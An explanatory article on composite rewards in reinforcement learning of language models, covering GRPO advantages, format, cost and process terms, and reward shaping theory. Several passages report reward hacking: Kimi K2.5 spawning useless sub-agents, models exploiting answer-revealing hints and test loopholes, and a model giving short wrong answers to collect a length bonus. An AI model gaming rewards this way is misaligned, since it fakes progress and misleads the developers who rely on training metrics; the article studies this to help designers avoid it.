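# Composite rewards in reinforcement learning, and why format, cost and process terms can improve without the target skill

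## How a composite reward trains a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward. For a maths problem, the reward can be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, and some teams use only that. More often, teams use a composite reward, which is the sum of several terms. These might include points for a correct answer, points for putting the answer where a program can find it, a deduction for length, and perhaps a small bonus for each tool call that works. The total can rise a lot while the model gets no better at the task.

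### From a score to a change in the model

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, such as the whole written solution to a maths problem. For an agent, a model that acts through tools, the rollout includes every search it makes and all the code it runs to reach its answer. A checking program, or sometimes a second model, then gives the rollout a reward.

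The *policy gradient* is the rule that converts rewards into changes to the model's parameters. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces output $y$ on task $x$, and $R(y)$ for the reward. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline, any number that does not depend on $y$. In words: for each output, find the direction that makes this output more probable, and move along it in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the baseline. If the reward falls short of the baseline, move the other way.

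The reward enters this formula only as a number, and no term represents why an output earned it. The designer's purpose therefore affects training only through the number each output gets.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the workhorse of this kind of training. An older method, PPO, gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO does without it. The policy attempts the same task $G$ times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

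$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

$A_i$ is the group-relative advantage of rollout $i$. For four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, up to rounding. When only the final result earns a reward, GRPO applies the 1.73 to every token of the correct rollout, including any false starts and unnecessary sentences.

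(Two safeguards surround this calculation, a limit on how far one update can move the policy and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but neither alters the advantages. Some later systems, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) among them, subtract the mean and skip the division.)

The same rewards can occur when all four answers are wrong. If only the first rollout puts its reasoning inside the required tags, and it receives a reward of 1 for doing so, the rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are again 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO then reinforces the correctly formatted wrong answer with the same weight it gave the correct solution.

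### The outcome reward and what designers add to it

The outcome reward is the part of a composite reward given for a correct final result. All other parts are auxiliary terms. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, lists low cost and high reliability as the outcome reward's main advantages, at least where answers are easy to verify.

The best-known composite is also one of the simplest. In January 2025 DeepSeek described, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), how it had trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. The reward had two parts:

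$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

For maths problems, the accuracy part compared the model's answer, which had to appear in a specified place such as a box, with the known answer. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between opening and closing "think" tags. The paper's introduction describes the reward as based only on correct answers, but its section on reward design gives format the same weight as accuracy. If each part is worth 1 point, a wrong answer with the right tags scores as much as a right answer without them.

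Even so, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. A composite reward can therefore accompany a large gain in skill, and the question is why this happens in some runs and not others. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models, including ones that grade intermediate steps, in this part of the training. It released neither the training data nor the full configuration. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many attempts by other groups to reconstruct the training recipe.

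Tool-using agents can fail in more ways than a model that solves a maths problem in a single response, and their rewards have more terms. Most of these terms fall into three kinds.

A *format reward* scores the layout of the output. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a small model to assign subtasks to other agents and tools. In every round, the model must write its reasoning in one pair of tags and its tool call in another, and the format reward is the average of the scores for each round.

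A *cost term* charges for tokens, tool calls, turns or time. The agents in *EnvFactory* (2026) use tools that read and change a database, and their reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}.$$

The outcome reward, $R_{\text{state}}$, compares the database at the end with the state it should be in. $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the agent's calls match a reference sequence. The two weights add to one, so increasing the weight on $R_{\text{traj}}$ reduces the weight on $R_{\text{state}}$ by the same amount. The last term is a penalty that grows when the agent makes an unnecessarily long series of calls.

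A *process reward* rewards intermediate steps. $R_{\text{traj}}$ is one example. *SEARL* (2026), on agents that build up a store of their own tools, has a more detailed set: one reward when a plan parses into executable subtasks, another when a newly written tool conforms to the registration format, and a third when a tool call runs and returns valid output. A computer can check all three instantly, but passing these checks doesn't show that the plan was good or that the tool call was worth making.

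Many designs combine different kinds of reward term. Two more examples are *ToolSciVer* (2026), on an agent that checks scientific claims using visual tools, and *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), on recovering from failed tool calls. The table lists them with the other three.

| Design | Result | Format | Cost | Steps and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* | final answer equals the label | tags in every round | efficiency, including length | parallel calls, variety of tools |
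| *EnvFactory* | final database state | – | long series of calls | match with reference calls |
| *SEARL* | task solved | required structure at each step | – | plan parses, tool registers, call runs |
| *ToolSciVer* | correct final answer | parseable final response | overlong output, excess tool use | malformed or failed calls |
| *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* | right tools and parameters | XML or JSON schema | distance from a target length | – |

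The auxiliary terms in such sums can be as large as the reward for a correct answer. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and can give another 1 for parallel calls and variety of tools, whether or not the answer is right.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

The first reason for the extra terms is that software has to be able to parse the model's output. If the answer extractor, the program that finds the final answer in the model's text, finds nothing, the outcome reward wrongly gives a correct solution zero. A tool call with a missing bracket does not run. The need for correct formatting is greatest early in training, so *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* lowers the maximum format reward from 3 to 2 as training goes on. The total reward cannot exceed 6, so correct syntax can still supply a third of the maximum at the end.

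The second reason for adding terms to the reward is to save money. Every token takes computing time, and models trained only on outcomes tend to write a lot of tokens, sometimes far more than an easy question needs. *ToolSciVer* uses a typical length penalty, which is zero up to a soft threshold and then grows linearly as the output approaches a hard limit. Large developers also penalize length. For reasoning and agent tasks, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3.2 with an outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. It reduced the length penalty for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant built to explore longer thinking, which suggests that the company regards the penalty as a way to save tokens and not as an aid to reasoning.

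The third reason follows from the GRPO formula. Suppose all four rollouts fail and the outcome reward is the only term. Every reward is 0, which is also the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is called an all-wrong group. An all-right group gives no signal either, though that is less of a concern. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ attempts all succeed or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a task it solves 5% of the time and a group of eight, that is about 66%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal, counting all-right and all-wrong groups together.

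When all four rollouts in a group are wrong, an auxiliary term usually still gives them different rewards, because they rarely have the same layout, length and number of working tool calls. The advantages then reflect only those differences.

Even when some attempts in the group succeed, a single reward at the end gives the model little information about a long piece of work. *DeepSeekMath* tried rewarding each reasoning step on the grounds that an end reward alone may be neither sufficient nor efficient for complex problems. Sometimes the designer also wants a behaviour that the model would hardly ever try by itself. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.5, trained that model to direct a team of sub-agents but found that it tended to do everything with one agent. The company added a term that rewarded starting sub-agents, so that the model would explore working in parallel.

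*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) left out format rewards because they can hinder exploration, and trained on correctness alone. It discarded groups of answers that were all wrong or all right. This avoids rewarding well-formatted wrong answers, but the model learns nothing from the hardest tasks until it happens to solve one.

### When the reward and the skill part ways

The *target metric* measures the skill that training is meant to improve, for example as the share of held-out problems the model solves. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. It can happen without any intent to cheat. When some rollouts happen to earn a reward term easily and their advantages are positive, the policy gradient makes such rollouts more common.

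Moonshot rewarded Kimi K2.5 for starting sub-agents, but the model could collect this reward by starting sub-agents that did nothing useful, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". To discourage this, the company added another auxiliary reward term for subtasks that sub-agents complete. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot also lowered the weights of both terms to zero during training so that the final model would optimise only the task result. The survey notes that Moonshot published too little detail for anyone to reproduce the design, including too little on what happens without each part.

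An auxiliary term can rise while the target skill stays flat or falls, and a graph of the total reward doesn't show which has happened. Suppose a model starts training with 30% of its answers correct and 20% in the required format, and each correct answer and each correctly formatted one adds 1 to the reward. The average reward is then 0.50. Three training runs could all raise it to 1.25. In the first, accuracy rises to 60% and format compliance to 65%, as intended. In the second, format compliance rises to 95% but accuracy stays at 30%. In the third, format compliance rises to 99% and accuracy falls to 26%.

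If the target skill stays flat while the total reward rises, training can waste computing time and mislead anyone who takes the rise for a gain in ability, but the model gets no worse at the task. Sometimes this is the result the designer wanted, as when a cost term halves the length of the answers and accuracy holds steady. A falling skill is worse, because more training then does more damage.

To stop its models from mixing English and Chinese in their reasoning, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency declined during training without this reward but held steady with it. Adding the reward left maths scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning, so the lower coding scores were a deliberate tradeoff rather than a result of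 reward hacking.

In the other, less benign episode, DeepSeek also trained with a learned model of which responses people find helpful, and the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-competition site, fell. This shows that a reward and a skill can move in opposite directions within a single run. It is not direct evidence about format rewards, because a policy can exploit a learned model's errors, while a simple check for tags has few errors to exploit. DeepSeek responded by limiting preference-based rewards to the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning.

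## Why the easiest term is learned first

A format reward can dominate a training run even though a check for tags has few errors to exploit. This is partly because of how the group-relative advantage is calculated. It is also because a model can earn reward only for things it already does sometimes, and it usually gets the format right far more often than the answer.

### Only differences inside a group count

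Take the simplest composite reward,

$$R = O + \beta\Phi,$$

where $O$ is the outcome reward, $\Phi$ an auxiliary term and $\beta$ its weight. Since GRPO measures each reward against the group's average, points that every rollout earns drop out, and the model learns only from differences between attempts at the same task.

The variance of the rewards in a group measures how large those differences are, and it splits into three parts:

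$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

The first part of the reward variance comes from some answers being right and others wrong. The second comes from differences in the auxiliary term, scaled down by the square of its weight. The covariance is positive when correct rollouts are more likely than incorrect ones to earn the auxiliary term, and negative when they are less likely. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) use this decomposition to work out when an extra term can help an agent, before they experiment with penalties for bad moves. They conclude that the term can help only if it varies between rollouts with the same outcome.

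With $\beta = 0.1$, the second part is multiplied by only 0.01, so it is negligible next to a sizable $\mathrm{Var}(O)$. But in an all-wrong group, $O$ is the same for every rollout, so $\mathrm{Var}(O)$ and the covariance are both zero, and all the variance comes from the second part.

With $\sigma_R = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$ for the group's standard deviation, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{O_i - \bar{O}}{\sigma_R} + \frac{\beta}{\sigma_R}\,(\Phi_i - \bar{\Phi}),$$

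with bars for group averages. The weight that the auxiliary term really has in the update is therefore $\beta/\sigma_R$. In an all-wrong group $\sigma_R = \beta\sigma_\Phi$, so $\beta$ cancels and the designer's choice of weight has no effect.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for correct formatting, and the model attempts a problem eight times. All eight answers are wrong, but four are correctly formatted. The rewards are four 0.1s and four 0s, with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Normalizing by these gives each correctly formatted answer an advantage of +1 and each of the others −1.

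Those are the same advantages that right and wrong answers get in an evenly split group. Cutting the weight to 0.001 doesn't change them, because the mean and the standard deviation both shrink by a factor of a hundred.

Now suppose one of the formatted answers is correct. The rewards are 1.1 once, 0.1 three times and 0 four times, and the advantages are about 2.62, −0.21 and −0.50. A wrong answer with the tags still has a higher advantage than one without them, but the gap has shrunk from 2 to 0.28, so one correct answer has cut the effective weight of formatting by a factor of about seven.

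| Eight rollouts | Weight on format | Advantages | Without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| all wrong, four formatted | 0.1 | +1, −1 | +0.05, −0.05 |
| all wrong, four formatted | 0.001 | +1, −1 | +0.0005, −0.0005 |
| four right, four wrong, all formatted | 0.1 | +1, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| one right and formatted, three wrong and formatted, four wrong and unformatted | 0.1 | 2.62, −0.21, −0.50 | 0.925, −0.075, −0.175 |

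So a small weight on the format term protects least on tasks the model cannot yet do. If the model solves a problem half the time, all eight rollouts in a group fail less than 0.5% of the time. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, all eight fail 92% of the time. On the hardest problems, which are often the reason for the training, the format term is nearly always the only part of the reward that differs between rollouts.

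In a mixed group, how training changes formatting depends mostly on which rollout is correct. The reward variance in this example is 0.1244, of which 0.1094 comes from correctness, 0.0025 from formatting alone and 0.0125 from their covariance, which is positive because the one correct rollout happened to be formatted. Formatted rollouts get an average advantage of +0.50 and unformatted ones −0.50. Without a format reward, the averages would still be +0.38 and −0.38. If the correct rollout had been unformatted, the averages would have been −0.24 for formatted rollouts and +0.24 for unformatted ones, even with the format reward.

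A chance association between a shortcut and real success in one group averages out over many groups, but a steady association doesn't. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how strongly several shortcuts were associated with real success during the first 60 training steps. The shortcuts took over between steps 68 and 478, and those with a weaker association took over later.

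### What the division does to a weight

The last column of the table gives the advantages when GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the all-wrong group they are ±0.05, a tenth of the advantages that right and wrong answers get in an evenly split group. This ratio matches the weight of 0.1, as the designer intended.

Strictly speaking, the cancellation is not quite complete, because implementations add a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, give the exact form for a group whose outcome rewards are all equal. In the notation used here it is

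$$A_i = \frac{\Phi_i - \bar{\Phi}}{\sigma_\Phi + \epsilon/\beta}.$$

They set $\epsilon$ to one millionth. In the eight-rollout example the weight would have to fall to about two millionths before the advantages halved.

A small bonus can have a large effect on training when rewards are divided by their spread within a group. Researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems without reference answers, counting the group's majority answer as correct. Rollouts that agreed with the majority got 1 and the others got −1. A further term, based on how the model's uncertainty varied along the solution, could change the reward of an agreeing rollout by at most 0.05, too little to rank a dissenting answer above an agreeing one. But when all the rollouts agreed, this term was the only source of differences in reward, and the division amplified them. The model therefore learned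 from groups that would otherwise have provided no training signal, even though their shared answer could be wrong. Average accuracy over four benchmarks ended 2.08 percentage points higher than with the same training without the extra term, which is consistent with amplification being harmless in itself if the term favours something worth learning.

The damage can also be total. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and rewarded them for predicting what they would see next. At each step the bonus was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, so the bonuses could total at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing the task.

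Every run that kept this bonus together with the usual division collapsed. The ALFWorld agents ended up predicting perfectly, using all 50 permitted steps and completing no tasks. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 and got final success rates of 0% or 1% each time. The largest advantages in all-wrong groups were between 7 and 9 at all three weights, with no trend. (They exceed those in the example because the software pooled every step of every rollout, up to 200 values, before dividing.)

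Wang then removed only the division. Success rose from about zero to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training with no prediction bonus and 52.6% for training with neither the bonus nor the division. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the differences among the three are well within the noise, but the rise from about zero is too large to be noise. Without the division, the prediction bonus did no harm, but it didn't help either.

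Another run replaced the bonus with random rewards of the same spread, which the agent could not increase. Success fell to 23.4%, though the agent never collapsed completely. Amplified noise therefore also hurts performance, because it obscures part of the signal from the outcome.

All-wrong groups are the extreme case of a problem that can arise whenever the outcome scores in a group are close together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 much the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the gap in quality is ten times larger in the first group. In its tests, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed factor gave faster improvement than dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025)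 found that removing the division helped when the reward was a noisy score from a learned model, and made little difference when the reward was sparse and reliable.

The division also has benefits. With a right-or-wrong reward and a solve rate of $p$, Bay and Yearick show that, for large groups, the expected update on a problem is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and to $p(1-p)$ without it. At $p = 0.01$ that is about 0.1 against 0.01, so the division gives rare successes much more weight. In their simulation of 6,000 problems, the quarter that were hardest at the start reached a mean solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Removing the division can also leave a wanted term too weak to learn, as happened with the output format in one of the tool-calling experiments in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

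### Easy behaviour gets a head start

The division explains why small weights fail, but easy terms tend to be learned first even without the division or with equal weights. The reason for this order starts with how often the model produces each behaviour before training begins.

The policy gradient can reinforce only what the policy samples. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that in GRPO, the expected push towards a particular correct answer is proportional to the probability the model already gives it. A correct answer that isn't sampled gets no push, and it loses probability as the sampled correct answers gain it. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) calculates that at a solve rate of 1%, a group of 16 gives no right-or-wrong signal about 85% of the time, and a group of 64 still gives none about 53% of the time. If half of the model's outputs have the right format, a group of 16 almost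 always contains both correctly and incorrectly formatted outputs, so it provides a signal for format.

An older piece of theory puts this into a formula. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a learner with several objectives and showed, for a simple case, that the gradient for an objective with success rate $J$ is proportional to

$$J(1-J).$$

The factor $1-J$ appears because less is left to learn as the success rate rises, and the factor $J$ appears because the learner has to succeed to get a reward. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the right answer, so only $1-J$ remains and a low initial success rate doesn't slow learning.

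For a format that the model gets right half the time, $J(1-J)$ is 0.25. For a skill that it gets right 1% of the time, it is about 0.01. With a weight of 0.1, the format's training signal is 0.025, still two and a half times that of the skill at full weight. These figures do not include any division by the standard deviation.

Following the formula over time shows roughly how long the delay is, assuming each behaviour depends on a single adjustable number and the two do not affect each other. Let one unit of time be how long formatting takes to go from 50% to 90% at full weight. A skill that starts at 5% then takes 2.9 units to reach 90%. A skill that starts at 1% takes 9.1 units, including 7.1 to get from 1% to 10%. During those 7.1 units, a graph of the total reward would show a quick rise from formatting and then almost no change.

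A weight of 0.1 would slow the formatting down to ten units, so a small weight holds an easy term back when training doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing removes this effect in groups where every answer is wrong. Most groups are like this while the model's skill is at 1%, so the low skill and the division make each other's effects worse.

Real behaviours affect each other because they share one network. In an example that Schaul and colleagues solve exactly, improving one objective interferes with the other. For more than half of the low starting points they considered, training at first improves only one objective, while the other stalls or gets worse. The second objective then starts from a very low level, and a long plateau follows. With eight objectives, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. This work models the mechanism using separate small tasks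 rather than terms in one reward, and it involves no language models.

Training runs with language models fit the pattern to varying degrees. *ToolRL* (2025), a paper on training models to call tools, reports that the format reward typically rose sharply within the first 30 steps, so it chose step 30 as the point for shifting weight to correctness.

*The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) compared two rewards on grade-school maths problems. The simpler one gave credit for a correct answer plus a small format bonus. The other combined a graded correctness score with terms for fluent text, visible reasoning steps and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. With the combined reward, the model quickly maximized the easier terms, such as fluency, but made little progress on correctness. It finished at 28% accuracy, against 40% with the simpler reward. This is weak evidence about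 the effect of auxiliary terms alone, because each reward was run only once, the test had only 100 problems, and the two rewards also scored correctness differently.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested the effect of ease more directly. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a loophole, a hint that gave away the answer, and varied how hard the hint was to use. The model took longer to exploit harder hints, but its final reward was close to the maximum in every condition.

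How often a behaviour occurs at the start of training still doesn't reliably predict when the model will learn it. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with exploitable loopholes, and noted when at least half of a model's attempts used one. Models that cheated more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach that point. The order of the problems, the number of rollouts per problem and the learning rate all affected the timing, and repeated runs of the same recipe differed by chance. These loopholes earn the outcome reward itself, so they compete with the target skill and are not auxiliary terms. The same probably holds for auxiliary terms, though, with a high initial rate giving a term an advantage but not determining when it is learned.

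### When a term stops mattering

A term is saturated once every rollout earns it. $\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)$ is then zero, so the term no longer affects the advantages. Its points still count towards the average reward, so the reward curve stays high.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how a term's influence fades as it nears saturation. If a share $q$ of outputs is formatted, the variance of the format score is $q(1-q)$. Without the division, the push toward formatting fades smoothly as $q$ nears 1, whereas with it the push fades only because fewer groups contain both formatted and unformatted outputs. In a group with eight wrong answers, seven of them formatted, the formatted outputs each get an advantage of +0.38 and the unformatted one gets −2.65, whatever the weight on the format term. When 90% of outputs are formatted, 57% of groups of eight still contain both kinds, compared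 with 8% of groups when 99% are formatted.

A yes-or-no format check can saturate completely, and so can a length penalty that applies only above a threshold, once all answers are below it. A per-token penalty keeps varying because two answers rarely have exactly the same length. It therefore keeps its influence in groups where every answer is wrong, and gains influence again late in training, when many groups contain only right answers and the outcome reward is again the same for every answer in the group. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), on agents that operate mobile phones, addresses that late stage by setting a minimum for the denominator, equal to the standard deviation that right-or-wrong rewards would have at a chosen high success rate, for instance 0.4 for a rate of 80%. An efficiency term with a small weight then has only a small influence, even when all attempts succeed and differ only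 in efficiency.

Learning the format first is harmless when the format reward saturates quickly and the model still solves some of its tasks afterwards. Supervised training can complete this stage before reinforcement learning starts. In *Segmentation before Answering* (2026), a model that marks regions of an image while reasoning first learned its tags from worked examples. During reinforcement learning, its format reward was high from the first step and stayed there, while its accuracy reward rose from about 0.35 to over 0.55. Nearly every rollout earned the format points, so most of the differences in reward between rollouts came from accuracy.

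The detour lasts when learning the easy term makes correct answers rarer. Suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time using long, untidy reasoning, then drops that reasoning as it learns a neat template, and its success rate falls to 1%. The share of eight-answer groups with no correct answer rises from 66% to 92%. The format term, or whichever auxiliary term still varies, then determines even more of the updates, and the model has fewer correct answers to help it relearn what it lost.

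Wang observed this full loop in one ALFWorld run, where the share of all-wrong groups rose to 100% and stayed there, just as the success rate reached zero. In these runs, removing the bonus prevented collapse only when Wang did it early. When Wang faded it out quickly, while success was still rising, the agent avoided collapse and finished at 40.1%, about nine points below ordinary training. With a slower fade, success began to fall while the bonus weight was still 0.068, and it did not recover during the roughly 30 final steps with almost no bonus. In another run, Wang switched off the division 70 steps after the collapse, and success was exactly 0% in each of the next 11 evaluations. By then the agent never completed a task, so its outcome rewards were all equal, and removing the prediction bonus could not restore the differences it needed to learn from.

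## When an added term leaves the goal unchanged

Removing a harmful bonus can come too late, so it helps to know beforehand which added terms leave the best policy unchanged. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a family of extra rewards that provably never changes which policy is best. A format bonus given at the end of a response is not in this family.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

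*Reward shaping* means adding small rewards along the way to guide a learner towards a distant goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to drive a bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for driving towards the target but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

Klassen's (2016) seminar slides on the 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrate the failure with a numerical example. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. Adding 3 for each step in the right direction makes a step forward worth 2, while a step back is still worth −1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever, so riding to the goal is no longer best.

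Subtracting 3 from the reward for each step back fixes this. A step forward and a step back then give a total reward of 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this repair. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might estimate how close the goal is. (This is the customary symbol, and it has nothing to do with the auxiliary term $\Phi$ above.) Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

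$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i F(s_i, s_{i+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The first remaining term, $\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's score by the same amount and can't change their order. But the agent's actions help determine where an attempt ends, so $\Phi(s_N)$ can change the order. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the guarantee holds only if $\Phi(s_N) = 0$ wherever an attempt stops.

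In an example from Grześ, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Reaching the first gives $100 + 10\gamma$ and reaching the second gives $1000\gamma$, so the second scores higher whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. A step limit also creates endings. When it stops an attempt, the potential of the last state must be set to zero, though the same state can keep its usual potential in attempts that continue past it. The same applies when a language model reaches its token limit.

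When the condition holds, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. This matters because training rarely finds the best policy.

Potential-based shaping changes a learner's starting point without changing its goal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial estimates of each action's value include the potential. GRPO keeps no such estimates. If it sums each rollout's shaping rewards into one score, every rollout in the group gets the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, because they all start from the same prompt. Subtracting the group's mean removes this total, so potential-based shaping has no effect in GRPO unless the training assigns the rewards to individual steps.

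Robotics researchers still use the method. In *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a model estimates a robot's progress from camera images, and this estimate serves as the potential, which is set to zero at the final states. Across 40 simulated tasks, average success was about 18 percentage points higher than with the task reward alone and the same amount of training. Li and Shi apply a related idea to language models, and one of their tests uses verified progress in a theorem prover. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a poor potential can still slow learning. Nie and colleagues built their model because progress estimates learned from elapsed time can reward a robot just after it drops the cup it was carrying.

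### Why a format bonus is different

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the final state is the finished response. A bonus of 0.2 for correct formatting, given at the end, amounts to a potential of 0.2 at every well-formatted final state and zero everywhere else. The guarantee does not hold when this end term is present. Wang's prediction bonus in ALFWorld had the same defect. It rewarded step-to-step changes in accuracy, which looks like a difference of potentials, but the final accuracy remained in the total.

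A designer could make the format bonus fit the theory by adding 0.2 when the model opens the right tags and subtracting it at the end of the response. The term would then add zero to every response's total, so two equally correct responses would get the same reward whatever their layout. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for converting exploration bonuses this way. In two small test environments, the method kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy.

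Such a conversion makes sense if formatting matters only because the answer extractor needs it. The outcome reward already gives zero for an answer the extractor can't read, so the best policy formats its answers correctly even without the bonus, which only has to speed up learning. If the designer wants tidy responses for their own sake, the bonus is meant to change the goal, so a theorem that guarantees an unchanged goal doesn't help.

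### A bonus smaller than the reward for a correct answer

A common defence of format bonuses is that they are safe when smaller than the reward for a correct answer. If correctness earns 1 and format earns 0.2, an unformatted correct answer scores 1 and a formatted wrong one scores 0.2. The defence holds for single responses, because no wrong answer outscores a correct one.

Training compares policies by their average reward, however, and averages can reverse the order.

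| Policy | Correct | Formatted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| tidy | 30% | 100% | 0.50 |
| more accurate | 40% | 30% | 0.46 |
| good at both | 40% | 100% | 0.60 |

Per hundred responses, the tidy policy has ten fewer correct answers than the more accurate one, which lowers its reward by 10 points, and 70 more formatted responses, which raises it by 14. At this weight, six extra formatted responses more than make up for one lost correct answer, even if they are responses to different problems.

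Lowering the weight to 0.1 ranks these two policies correctly, at 0.40 and 0.43. But if the more accurate policy solved only 35% of the problems, it would score 0.38 and again rank below the other. With a weight of $\beta$, a policy that has a higher average reward than another can be less accurate by at most $\beta$, which is one percentage point when the weight is 0.01.

This limit assumes that training raises the average reward, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can make that assumption false. By the reasoning behind the limit, Wang's prediction bonus should have lowered the success rate by at most one percentage point, but the agents ended up completing no tasks.

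### When one policy can be good at both

The last row of the table is a good reply to the objection about averages. A policy that solves 40% of the problems and formats every response scores 0.60, more than either of the others. If some policy achieves both the highest possible accuracy and perfect formatting, every policy that maximises the sum does too. This condition probably comes close to holding for most format rewards, because tags take up only a few tokens and needn't interfere with the reasoning. The best policy under the composite reward is then still a good one, and the harm comes from training that stops or gets stuck before reaching it.

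Other terms conflict with correctness more directly. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a response shorter than 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone gave the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The model trained on the sum of both rewards gave a wrong answer in eight tokens. Both responses earn 1 point under the summed reward, the first for correctness and the second for length.

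Li and colleagues analyse a simplified version of this choice. In its plainest form, the model can either give a short guess, which always earns the auxiliary term, or try to solve the problem, which earns the outcome reward with probability $\rho$ and never earns the auxiliary term. If the auxiliary term has weight $\beta$, the guess earns $\beta$ and the attempt earns $\rho$ on average. Trying is the better policy only if

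$$\rho > \beta.$$

So the bonus has to be smaller than the reward for a correct answer multiplied by the chance of getting one. A weight of 0.2 is low enough for a problem the model solves half the time, but on a problem it solves 5% of the time, the best policy under this reward is to give up.

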